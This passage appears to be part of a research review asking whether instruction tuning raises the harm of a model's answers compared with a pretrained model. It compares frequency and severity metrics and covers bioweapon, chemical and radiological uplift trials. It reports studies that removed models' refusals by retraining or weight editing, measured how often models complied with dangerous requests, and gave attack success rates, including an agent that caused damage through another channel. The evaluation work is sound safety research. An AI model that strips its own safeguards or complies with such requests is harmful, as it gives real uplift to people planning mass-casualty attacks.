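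If only the answers earned points, the pretrained model averaged about 0.62 per answer and the tuned model about 0.71, which lowers the multiplier from 2.1 to 1.15. Ten replies are too few to rely on, and some of the direct answers may have been harmless, but the doubling could come mostly from the tuned model answering more often. If incoherent text counts as a harmful reply of very low quality, tuning nearly doubled the severity of harmful replies. If incoherent text is counted separately, tuning mostly made harmful answers more frequent and improved each one only a little. Expected harm is the same either way, but an evaluator who switches between the two methods could count the improvement twice or miss it.

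### Separating instruction following from knowledge

A high harmfulness score doesn't prove that a model has dangerous knowledge. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest StrongREJECT score, the top-scoring version of Qwen3 8B got 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent. The test has ten choices per question, so guessing would earn 10 percent. This version got a higher harmfulness score than the ones that kept their abilities, but it would probably have been less useful to a criminal.

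Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured knowledge and willingness separately. They estimated knowledge with the harmless multiple-choice questions in WMDP. They took the model's answer to be whichever of the four letters it assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. They estimated willingness by sending openly dangerous questions and counting how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities".

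The table gives their biology results for tuned Llama-3 models, before and after a small amount of further training on harmful examples:

| Size | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2% | 58% | 57% | 0.33 |
| 3B | 3% | 70% | 67% | 0.47 |
| 8B | 0% | 73% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 70B | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 405B | 3% | 80% | 85% | 0.68 |

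Removing the refusals changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point at any size, so Meta's safety training had made the models less willing to answer but no less knowledgeable. The product of accuracy and compliance doubled between the smallest and largest model. Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by 1.4, so knowledge and willingness contributed about equally. This comparison also depends on the zero point, because accuracy rose by a factor of 1.9 when measured from the 25 percent that guessing would earn.

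In these results, the quality of a model's answers could also fall while its knowledge stayed the same. Dombrowski and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge the answers. The retraining that removed Llama-3 8B's refusals lowered its quality score from 93 to 70 percent, while its accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 73 percent. A second method, which edited the model's weights without training, raised compliance to 98 percent and lowered the quality score only to 92 percent. Retraining lowered the largest model's quality score by only five percentage points.

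The drop in quality casts doubt on one result from Wang and colleagues, who used a similar kind of retraining to remove their chat models' refusals. If it damaged the answers in the same way, the chat models were a weak stand-in for a proper helpful-only model, and the finding that pretrained models beat them when given careful examples shows less than it seems to.

A model can also comply with dangerous requests without having the knowledge to answer them well. The tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters complied with 74 percent of the dangerous biology questions with its original safeguards intact, but its accuracy was only 51 percent. The 72-billion-parameter version complied with 21 percent and had an accuracy of 84 percent. Measuring compliance alone would make the small model look more than three times as dangerous as the large one.

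Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the product will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. It also assumes that a model is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Choosing the right letter is much easier than writing a procedure, so the accuracy score leaves out most of what instruction tuning improves. All the models in the study were instruction-tuned, so the results show how severity might grow with knowledge but not how it changes with tuning.

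*HarmProfile* looks for a link between severity and capability across 23 recent models from 13 families. Its harmfulness score gives equal weight to StrongREJECT and to how often a judge found a model's outputs more harmful than those of other models. The researchers compared this score with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.149), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur about 15 percent of the time if harmfulness and rating were unrelated.

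The p-value corresponds to a sample of about 18 models, presumably those that had a rating. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative (−0.14) to strong (0.70). There was better evidence of a correlation between the rating and the variety of harmful outputs (0.55, p = 0.018). Within one family, Qwen 3.5, harmfulness rose from 0.40 at 9 billion parameters to 0.66 at 27 billion. It was 0.63 for a model with 122 billion parameters that uses only 10 billion at a time.

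LMArena ratings measure more than knowledge, because voters also reward answers that are clear and do what the prompt asked. So a strong correlation between rating and severity would have been hard to interpret, since it could reflect better instruction following as much as greater capability. Developers of highly rated models may also do more safety training, which would weaken the correlation. *HarmProfile* therefore doesn't show whether more capable models give more severe answers.

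### Different tuning of the same pretrained model

Some of the largest differences are between two tuned versions of one pretrained model. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) sent 70 models 509 programming requests involving malware, copyright violations and other harmful uses. A classifier labeled each reply as a refusal, harmless information, an answer with a warning or a direct answer. Three of the researchers labeled 1,000 replies by hand, with almost perfect agreement, to train and test the classifier.

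The study reports that some fine-tuned models did significantly worse than their base models. It included only chat models, some of them specialized in code, so the "base" was either a model that had already been tuned or the original developer's tuned version of the same pretrained model, not the pretrained model itself.

The ranking, which runs from the fewest direct answers to the most, still shows how much the choice of tuning matters. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 13B came 5th out of 70, while Nous Hermes, which another developer built on Llama 2 13B, came 69th. Meta's tuned Llama 3 8B came 32nd, and a Hermes model of the same size, also built on Llama 3, came 66th. The models in each pair probably had much the same knowledge from pretraining, so the difference in how often they answered directly must have come mostly from tuning.

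The labels don't show whether any of the code worked, so this is evidence about frequency rather than severity. The effect of size was the reverse of what Dombrowski and colleagues found after removing safeguards. Larger models gave somewhat fewer direct answers (a correlation of −0.27). The two results are compatible because Al-Kaswan and colleagues left in place any safeguards the models had, and a larger model can know more but also refuse more often.

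### When the weak form holds

The evidence for the weak form of the multiplier claim is strongest when the same plain request goes to a pretrained model that doesn't already behave like an assistant and to a tuned model that rarely refuses. Results from all five pairs tested by Wang and colleagues and from the unmodified Mistral pair support the claim. The reported differences range from 14 percent to a doubling, but they depend on the scale and on how the evaluator counts incoherent replies. None of the graders checked whether the instructions would work. The Qwen3 results show that the effect isn't universal, although those models had been modified first.

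Giving a pretrained model worked examples shrinks its gap with tuned models, but it isn't clear that this closes the gap. On ordinary requests, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples. Since 50 percent would mean equal quality, the examples removed 40 percent of InstructGPT's lead. On harmful requests, Wang and colleagues found that pretrained models with careful examples outperformed chat models, but retraining may have damaged those chat models. A well-trained helpful-only model might have stayed ahead.

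The multiplier therefore depends on the user. It is probably largest for someone who types a question and takes the first reply, and smaller for someone who knows how to prompt a pretrained model. For someone who can retrain the model, it may be close to 1.

The missing experiment would start from one pretrained model and build a helpful-only version of it by instruction tuning, instead of stripping the refusals from a chat model. Both models would then get the same harmful requests in two ways, plainly and with the same worked examples:

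| | Plain request | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | A | B |
| Helpful-only model | C | D |

Experts would judge what share of the harmful answers in each cell was usable. The ratio C/A is the multiplier for a casual user, and D/B is the multiplier for a user who can write good examples. If C/A were 3 and D/B were 1, tuning would only have saved users the trouble of prompting well. If both were 3, tuning would have given even skilled users something they couldn't get from the pretrained model.

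Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the multiplier shrinks as models grow, as the Llama-3 results suggest. Giving the pretrained and tuned models the same multiple-choice test would show whether tuning had changed the model's knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* notes that its software is designed for chat models and may need adapting for pretrained ones before it can be used for these tests.

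Smaller effects take more answers to detect. If 40 percent of one model's harmful answers were usable and 60 percent of the other's, about 95 answers from each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the shares were 50 and 55 percent, the same chance would require about 1,560 answers from each model, all to different requests. A multiplier as small as the one for Llama-3 8B would be expensive to detect with expert graders.

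## From a usable answer to harm in the world

A grader might find that a tuned model's answer covers 1.5 times as many of the necessary steps as a pretrained model's. Someone using the tuned model's answer could be 125 times as likely to succeed, or hardly more likely, depending on what they can do without the model.

### What a missing step costs

Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and fails unless all ten go right. The pretrained model's answer supplies six steps and the tuned model's supplies nine, a plausible difference given how much tuning helps with long answers. The reader has to work out each missing step alone and succeeds with probability r, so with g missing steps the plan's chance of success is rᵍ.

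| Reader | Chance of filling a gap | Success with six steps supplied | Success with nine steps supplied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.16% | 20% | 125 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 66% | 90% | 1.4 |

The tuned model's answer adds about 20 successes per 100 attempts by novices and 24 per 100 attempts by experts, although the ratios suggest that tuning matters mainly for novices. The increase in expected harm depends on these differences and on how many novices and experts try, so an evaluator can't estimate it from the ratios alone.

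Other sources of help also shrink the ratio. If a search engine raises the novice's chance of filling a gap from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of success rises to 13 percent with the pretrained model's answer and 60 percent with the tuned model's, and the ratio falls to 4.6.

The calculation assumes that gaps are independent, meaning that people who fill one are no more likely to fill the next. That is unlikely, because people differ in skill. Suppose novices still fill a gap 20 percent of the time on average, but one in ten has the expert's skill and the other nine have a 12 percent chance. With nine steps supplied, 20 percent succeed, as before. With six supplied, 6.6 percent succeed instead of 0.16 percent, nearly all of them from the skilled tenth, so the ratio between the two success rates falls from 125 to 3.

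It also assumes that every supplied step is correct. Suppose instead that each is correct with probability c and that the reader never notices an error. Each step from the model then multiplies the chance of success by c, whereas the reader's own attempt would have multiplied it by r. The three additional steps therefore multiply the chance of success by (c/r)³. If c is 0.9, this ratio is 91 for the novice and exactly 1 for the expert, who is as reliable as the model.

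The three additional steps may well be the least reliable, since a tuned model tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with something plausible. If each step is right only half the time, the three still make the novice 16 times as likely to succeed, but they cut the expert's chance by more than four-fifths. A real expert would probably catch some of the errors and so get more out of flawed answers than this simple calculation implies.

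### Most harmful requests are cheap to carry out

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, build the difficulty of acting on an answer into a safety metric:

expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | response)

They assume that execution becomes less likely as *execution cost* rises. They score this cost, which covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk involved, from 1 to 5. Level 1 acts, such as writing a threatening message, racist abuse or misinformation, need basic internet skills at most. Level 5 acts need world-class expertise and extensive resources.

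An open-weight OpenAI model labeled the cost of harmful requests in two large collections of real chatbot conversations, which averaged 1.35 and 1.13. The average cost in four widely used safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT and HarmBench, was 1.47 times as high. That ratio understates the difference because no harmful request can score below 1. Benchmark requests averaged about 0.83 points above that minimum, 3.4 times the real requests' average of about 0.24. The labels are rough but usable, because on 115 requests that people had also labeled, the model chose the same level 68 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time.

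Chen and colleagues also found that models refuse low-cost requests less reliably than high-cost ones of similar severity. One of OpenAI's open-weight models gave harmful replies to 6.9 percent of middle-severity requests at cost level 1 and to none at cost level 5.

The ten-step plan is therefore an unusual case for the multiplier claim. Someone who wants a threatening message has almost nothing left to work out, so a more complete answer can't make them much more likely to follow through. Only a small minority of requests have large ratios, but that minority includes those with the worst possible outcomes, and people disagree about how much weight such outcomes deserve. The collections may also miss some of the most dangerous requests, since a person planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a public chatbot that records conversations.

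The metric can't measure the multiplier. Its formula conditions on the response, but the labeling model was given only the request, so a vague reply and a complete reply to the same request get the same cost and the same probability of execution. If a pretrained model and a tuned one both answer, the metric scores them as equally harmful regardless of what they wrote. A better version would label the cost based on the reply as well as the request, for a reader with a stated level of skill. For a novice, the same request might have a cost of 4 with a fragmentary answer and 3 with a complete one.

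### Trials of planning and computer work

A more direct way to measure the effect of an answer is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how well the two groups perform. The difference is the model's *uplift*. Developers have mostly run such trials on planning an attack, because nobody can safely let participants carry one out.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes a 2024 trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. The experts given a model used a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing, while the students given one used the ordinary GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, model access raised the average accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. A larger gain for experts would fit the ten-step example,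 but the difference may have come from the ordinary model's refusals.

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, apparently counting only models current in July 2025.

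*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier trials in which plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, and plans written with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The trials included so few people that one or two unusually good plans could change these ratios a good deal. A plan's score is also different from its chance of working. In the ten-step example, the two answers would score 6 and 9, a ratio of 1.5, while the ratio of success rates is 125 for one reader and 1.4 for another.

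A 2024 Anthropic trial came closer to testing how instruction following affects harm, because it included both a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of Claude 3. Comparing the two versions can show how refusals affect a user's performance, but not how instruction tuning affects it.

In a much larger trial at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with little scientific training plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned with a search engine. Another used a pre-release Amazon model from the start, and a third planned without the model, then used it to revise the plan a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revisions. Only the uplift for radiological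 plans met this standard.

The experts also rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 69 percent of the chemical plans and 68 percent of the radiological ones. Despite these similar ratings, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological field, possibly because people planning a chemical attack could find more of what they needed with a search engine. An evaluator who graded only the model's answers would have missed this difference.

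The technical and operational experts estimated the chance that a plan would succeed in delivering the weapon. The lower of the two groups' averages was 23 percent for radiological plans and 11 percent for chemical ones. These are informed guesses, since nobody carried out any of the plans. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

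The largest effects come from work that people can finish at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4.

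The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' answers. On one set of virology tasks, novices with models scored slightly lower than the controls (0.534 against 0.582). Both groups had the scientific paper describing the main method, so a model may add little for people who already have a good source. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks, and the models sometimes refused to help.

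### Trials in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the process of building a virus, without written procedures or teachers. Seventy-six had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' separate safety filters switched off.

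Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a moderate loss and a large gain.

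The models did seem to help people get further. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. Such progress can leave the final success rate unchanged if every step is necessary and the same hard one stops nearly everyone. It could still matter to someone with more time or a skilled partner.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Instruction tuning can't change the fact that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

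Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026) looked for another explanation in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on one task that began with choices people could make at a computer and ended with hands-on work. Of the 77 people who could use models, 60 requested materials for the task. Of those 60, 33 used the right components, 29 of the 33 also used the right method, and 12 of the 29 succeeded.

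The original study counted 56 people as choosing correctly, including many who had ordered wrong components along with the right ones. Only 21 percent of those 56 managed the hands-on part, compared with 41 percent of the people who chose correctly on the new count. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled in the laboratory. But the models often gave wrong advice, so the assumption that supplied steps are correct did not hold, and bad advice may explain part of what looked like a lack of manual skill.

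Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now believes its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, though not enough to replace scarce human experts.

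A smaller trial points in the same direction as the pooled estimate but adds little to its precision. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favor would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Some participants complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work, though most graders would give extra credit for that detail.

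A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes from trials by Hong and Zhang and their colleagues that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The trials differed in tasks and measures as well as setting, but the conclusion fits the step-by-step calculation. A text answer can completely fill a gap in knowledge but only partly fill a gap that takes practice to close.

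Uplift in a laboratory also need not raise harm outside it proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. That would make sense if the people whom models can help account for about a quarter of the current risk, because multiplying that quarter by five doubles the total. The forecast deserves limited weight, though. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without.

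### The missing pretrained arm

None of these trials included a group that used a pretrained model. They measure how much a tuned model helps people who already have internet access, so they don't test the multiplier claim, which is about how much more a tuned model helps than a pretrained one.

These trials can still put a rough ceiling on the multiplier. People with a pretrained model and the internet should do at least as well as people with only the internet, because they can ignore the model. If so, replacing a pretrained model with a tuned one can't raise success by a larger factor than giving a tuned model to people who had only the internet. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval then implies that the tuned models of mid-2025 probably had a multiplier below about 2.6 for novices like theirs on a typical laboratory task. For the computer tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial,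 the best estimate of the ceiling is higher, at about 3.4.

This argument fails if people can't ignore bad advice. A pretrained model that wasted its users' time or led them into mistakes could leave them worse off than with the internet alone, and the true multiplier could then exceed the ceiling. The ceiling also applies only to the people, tasks and models in each trial. Even so, the ceiling makes a factor like 125 look unlikely for novices who can also search the web.

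Two recent trials compared models with each other, which is the design needed to answer the question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one where novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using only one model, either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3. The sample was small and included a large outlier. Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial couldn't establish even that because no group worked without a model.

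In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours for a harmless task, making a program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The same experiment with a pretrained model and a helpful-only version of it would measure the multiplier directly, at least on harmless work.

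Measuring speed or progress would also require fewer participants than counting completed tasks. If 5 percent of people completed a task with the pretrained model and 10 percent with the tuned one, a trial would need about 430 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Each group would be nearly three times the size of Hong and colleagues' whole trial.

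### When the text itself does the damage

All these trials concern *plan-dependent* harms, which happen only if someone acts successfully on what the model wrote. Other harms are *text-borne*, meaning that reading the text is enough to hurt someone, possibly the user. A threatening message can frighten its target even if it is clumsy and repetitive, and racist abuse can hurt people without anyone having to fill in missing steps.

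Which model is more dangerous depends on the kind of harm, even when the replies are the same. In the invented split of 1,000 requests, the pretrained model gave 168 unusable harmful replies and 52 usable ones, while the chat model gave 20 and 80. If the requests were for plans, only the usable replies would matter, and the chat model would do about 1.5 times as much harm. If they were for abusive messages and every harmful reply hurt equally, the pretrained model would do 2.2 times as much harm, with 220 harmful replies to the chat model's 100.

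Quality still has some effect on harm from the text itself. When instructed to write biased text, InstructGPT produced output that scored 40 percent higher for toxicity than GPT-3's, and a tuned model is also better at including details about a particular victim. If each of the chat model's abusive messages did 1.4 times as much harm as one of the pretrained model's, its total harm would equal that of 140 of the pretrained model's messages. That is still well below the pretrained model's 220, so for abuse, unlike for long plans, a moderate fall in frequency can easily outweigh the gain in quality.

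Fraud is an intermediate case. Chen and colleagues put copying a phishing template at their lowest level of execution cost, because almost anyone can do it. But a fraudulent message works only if the victim believes it, so better writing can raise its success rate even when there are no technical steps to fill in. One convincing message can also be sent to thousands of people. A low execution cost therefore doesn't reliably mean that answer quality is unimportant.

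Before grading any replies, evaluators should sort harmful requests by how the damage would happen. A scale designed for plans gives high scores to specific, complete instructions, so it would give a short, vague threat a low score even if the threat terrified the person who received it.

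## Combining frequency and severity into one comparison

Once an evaluator has counted and graded each model's harmful replies, comparing the two models' expected harm is simple arithmetic. The harder decisions are how much an unusable reply should count and whether very severe harm deserves extra weight.

### The break-even rule

If both models get the same harmful requests, the expected harm per request is the frequency of harmful replies times their conditional severity. The tuned model therefore has the higher expected harm when

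tuned severity / pretrained severity > pretrained frequency / tuned frequency

A tuned model has higher expected harm than the pretrained model if the average severity of its harmful replies rises by a larger factor than their frequency falls. If tuning makes harmful replies a quarter as frequent, for example, they must be more than four times as severe on average for the tuned model to be more dangerous. A helpful-only model may give harmful replies more often than the pretrained model does, in which case its expected harm is higher even if those replies are no more severe.

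The rule compares the models per request, so it leaves out how much people use them. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If 1,000 people own the car, it causes about one death a century, and if 10 million do, it causes 100 a year. To compare two models in actual use, an evaluator should multiply the left side of the rule by the number of harmful requests the tuned model gets for each one the pretrained model gets.

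### Ten thousand harmful requests

Suppose that each model gets the same 10,000 harmful requests and gives one reply to each. All the counts are invented:

| | Pretrained model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or off-topic text | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Harmful, unusable | 5,940 | 1,200 |
| Harmful, usable | 60 | 800 |

The tuned model's harmful replies are three times rarer, but 40 percent of them are usable, compared with 1 percent of the pretrained model's. Let a usable reply do one unit of damage and an unusable one do u units. The totals are:

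Pretrained model: 60 + 5,940u

Tuned model: 800 + 1,200u

The two models do equal harm when u = 740/4,740, or about 0.16. The tuned model does more harm when an unusable reply does less than about 16 percent of the damage of a usable one.

For a plan-dependent harm, where someone has to act on the reply, u is usually small. If u is zero, the tuned model does 13 times as much harm as the pretrained model. But the pretrained model gives so many unusable replies that raising u to just 0.01 lowers the ratio to 6.8.

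The value of u also depends on the reader. In the earlier example of a ten-step plan, a novice filled each gap with probability 0.2 and an expert with probability 0.9. Suppose unusable replies supply six steps, usable ones supply nine, and only the improvement over no reply counts. The novice's chance of success rises from almost nothing to 0.16 percent with an unusable reply and to 20 percent with a usable one, so u is 0.008 and the tuned model does 7.5 times as much harm as the pretrained model. The expert would succeed 35 percent of the time without help, 66 percent with six steps and 90 percent with nine, so u is about 0.56 and the pretrained model does 2.3 times as much harm as the tuned model.

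The expert's result looks odd because an expert can still use a six-step answer. Evaluators should therefore repeat the comparison for readers of different skill levels. Many of a pretrained model's unusable replies contain far fewer than six of the ten steps, which would push u back toward zero even for experts.

For a text-borne harm, where reading the text is enough to hurt someone, u is much higher. If a clumsy abusive message does 70 percent as much damage as a well-written one, the totals are 4,218 for the pretrained model and 1,640 for the tuned one, so the pretrained model does 2.6 times as much harm.

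Real users send both kinds of request. Suppose that 1 percent of the harmful requests are for plans and the rest are for abusive messages, that the table's proportions hold for each kind, and that u is 0 for plans and 1 for abuse. The tuned model then does more harm overall only if a usable plan does at least 535 times as much damage, on average, as an abusive message. This average includes plans that nobody carries out. If one usable plan in 10,000 led to a death and the plans did no other damage, the two models would do equal harm if one death counted as much as about 5 million abusive messages. Testing cannot settle whether a death should be weighted that way.

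### Counting refusals twice

Multiplying an average StrongREJECT score by the share of requests the model complied with counts every refusal twice, because Souly and colleagues already score each refusal as 0.

This mistake can reverse the comparison. Suppose usable replies in the table score 0.8, unusable ones score 0.1 and everything else scores 0. Averaged over all 10,000 requests, the pretrained model scores 0.064 and the tuned model 0.076, so the tuned model is slightly more harmful. If the evaluator then multiplies these averages by the frequencies of 60 and 20 percent, the results are 0.039 and 0.015, and the tuned model looks 2.5 times safer. The mistake always favors the model that refuses more, which in most comparisons is the safety-trained one.

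There are two correct methods. An evaluator can average severity over all requests, which already accounts for frequency, or average it over the harmful replies alone (0.107 and 0.38 in this example) and multiply by the frequency. Dombrowski and colleagues could safely multiply accuracy by compliance because refusals did not lower their accuracy scores.

### Equal averages with different tails

Even a correctly calculated average can be the same for two models that pose different risks. Suppose one model gives harmful replies to 30 percent of requests, with an average severity of 0.3, and another gives them to 10 percent, with an average severity of 0.9. Both have an expected harm of 0.09. If only replies with a severity above 0.5 are good enough to act on, the second model could be much more dangerous.

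In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) sent 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects to each of 11 models and had three language models judge the replies for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. They combined the judgments into one risk score per prompt, and reported both the average score and the average over the worst 5 percent of prompts. The two measures rank Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differently. Gemini had a slightly higher average risk score overall (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower one over its worst prompts (3.50 against 3.78).

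However, that was the only pair to change places. For these 11 models, the average was a good guide to the tail. Every pair whose tails differ by a factor of two also has averages at least 2.8 times apart. The main results therefore don't support the claim by Abhishek and colleagues that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails.

The average score may be a worse guide when one of the models is pretrained. All 11 models were tuned, and their scores may well be spread in similar ways. A pretrained model that gives thousands of weak replies and a tuned model that gives hundreds of strong ones have differently shaped score distributions, and averages can mislead when the shapes differ.

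### Four rules for weighing severity

An evaluator who cares especially about severe harm can choose a rule that gives it more weight. The table applies four rules to the 10,000 requests:

| Rule | Pretrained model | Tuned model | Tuned model is worse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (total) | 60 + 5,940u | 800 + 1,200u | u is below 0.16 |
| Chance of a usable reply | 0.6% | 8% | always |
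| Average of the worst 5% | 0.12 + 0.88u | 1 | u is below 1 |
| Total of squared severity | 60 + 5,940u² | 800 + 1,200u² | u is below 0.40 |

*Expected harm* treats ten replies that each do one unit of damage as exactly as bad as one reply that does ten.

A *threshold rule* counts the replies above some level of severity and ignores how far above it they are. Most published results use one, the attack success rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on provoking harmful output and found that 66 reported such a rate. Twenty-three of the 76 gave no definition of harm.

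The choice of threshold can decide which model looks worse. In the 10,000 requests, the tuned model looks 13 times worse if the threshold separates unusable from usable replies, but the pretrained model looks three times worse if the threshold is low enough to include the unusable ones. Wan and colleagues saw a similar effect in real replies that a judge had rated from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 percent when they counted ratings of 3 or more and 1.3 percent when they counted only 5s. With a judge that used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate varied much less, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent across several cutoffs, because the judge gave nearly every reply a score close to 0 or 10.

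*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) uses several thresholds together so that a high score on one quality can't make up for a low score on another. It grades replies to harmful text and images, and counts a breach only if the reply scores at least 3 out of 10 for harmfulness and 3 out of 5 for doing what the user asked. The level of detail then determines whether the breach was complete, partial or borderline. This would stop a short refusal from earning a high mark just for being clear and accurate, as happened with the five-part scores for pretrained LLaMA2 models. Jia and colleagues also wanted to identify rare events with a high impact, but their final score is poorly suited to this because harm beyond the threshold of 3 doesn't change it. A detailed reply about a minor offense and one about a threat to human existence get the same final score and differ only in their separate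 harmfulness ratings.

A binary count can also miss a serious event. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses a severity scale to grade what AI agents do with their tools. One defense reduced the attack success rate to zero, but one episode (2 percent) still reached level 4 because the agent did the damage through a different channel.

The third rule in the table is *conditional value at risk*, the average severity of the worst cases, here the worst 5 percent, or 500 requests. All of the tuned model's worst 500 replies are usable, compared with 60 of the pretrained model's, so the tuned model is worse by this rule for any u below 1. That holds even for the abusive messages, where the pretrained model did 2.6 times as much harm in total. The rule leaves out thousands of hurtful messages because they fall outside the worst 5 percent.

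The result also depends on the size of the tail. If the evaluator averages only the worst 0.5 percent, both models' tails consist entirely of usable replies and the models tie. Averaging the worst 60 percent gives the same verdict as expected harm. An evaluator should fix the percentage before seeing the results. The data also limit what the tail can contain. The worst 5 percent of the prompts in *SHARP* is only about 45 prompts, too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in a million requests.

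The fourth rule multiplies frequency by *severity to a power* k. Suppose that tuning makes harmful replies 10 times rarer and 5 times worse. With k = 1, the tuned model has half the pretrained model's expected harm. With k = 2, it counts as 2.5 times as bad, since 5² / 10 = 2.5. The verdict flips where 5ᵏ = 10:

k = ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43

This calculation is exact only if all of a model's harmful replies are equally severe. Otherwise, the evaluator has to raise each reply's severity to the power before averaging. In the 10,000 requests with u = 0, squaring each reply's severity leaves the tuned model 13 times as bad, because a usable reply's severity of 1 is still 1 when squared. Squaring the average severities of 0.01 and 0.4 instead would make it look 533 times as bad.

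### Checking the severity scale first

Before choosing an exponent, an evaluator should check whether the severity scale is proportional to damage, because most scales aren't. Chen and colleagues, for example, rate severity from 1 (low harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm). If those ratings are used directly in their expected-harm formula, a catastrophic harm counts only five times as much as a low one. Few people would accept that ratio, even among those who see no reason to give severe outcomes extra weight.

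Suppose the "5 times worse" in the last example came from such a scale, with the pretrained model's replies at level 1 and the tuned model's at level 5. If actual damage rises tenfold with each level, a level 5 reply does 10,000 times as much damage as a level 1 reply. The tuned model's expected harm is then 1,000 times the pretrained model's instead of half, even without an exponent.

An exponent can either correct a compressed scale, which is a factual matter that evidence could in principle settle, or express the view that severe harm matters more than its size suggests. An evaluator who uses one should say which purpose it serves. Otherwise, two people may argue about values when they disagree about what a score of 4 means.

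### Precedents from industrial safety

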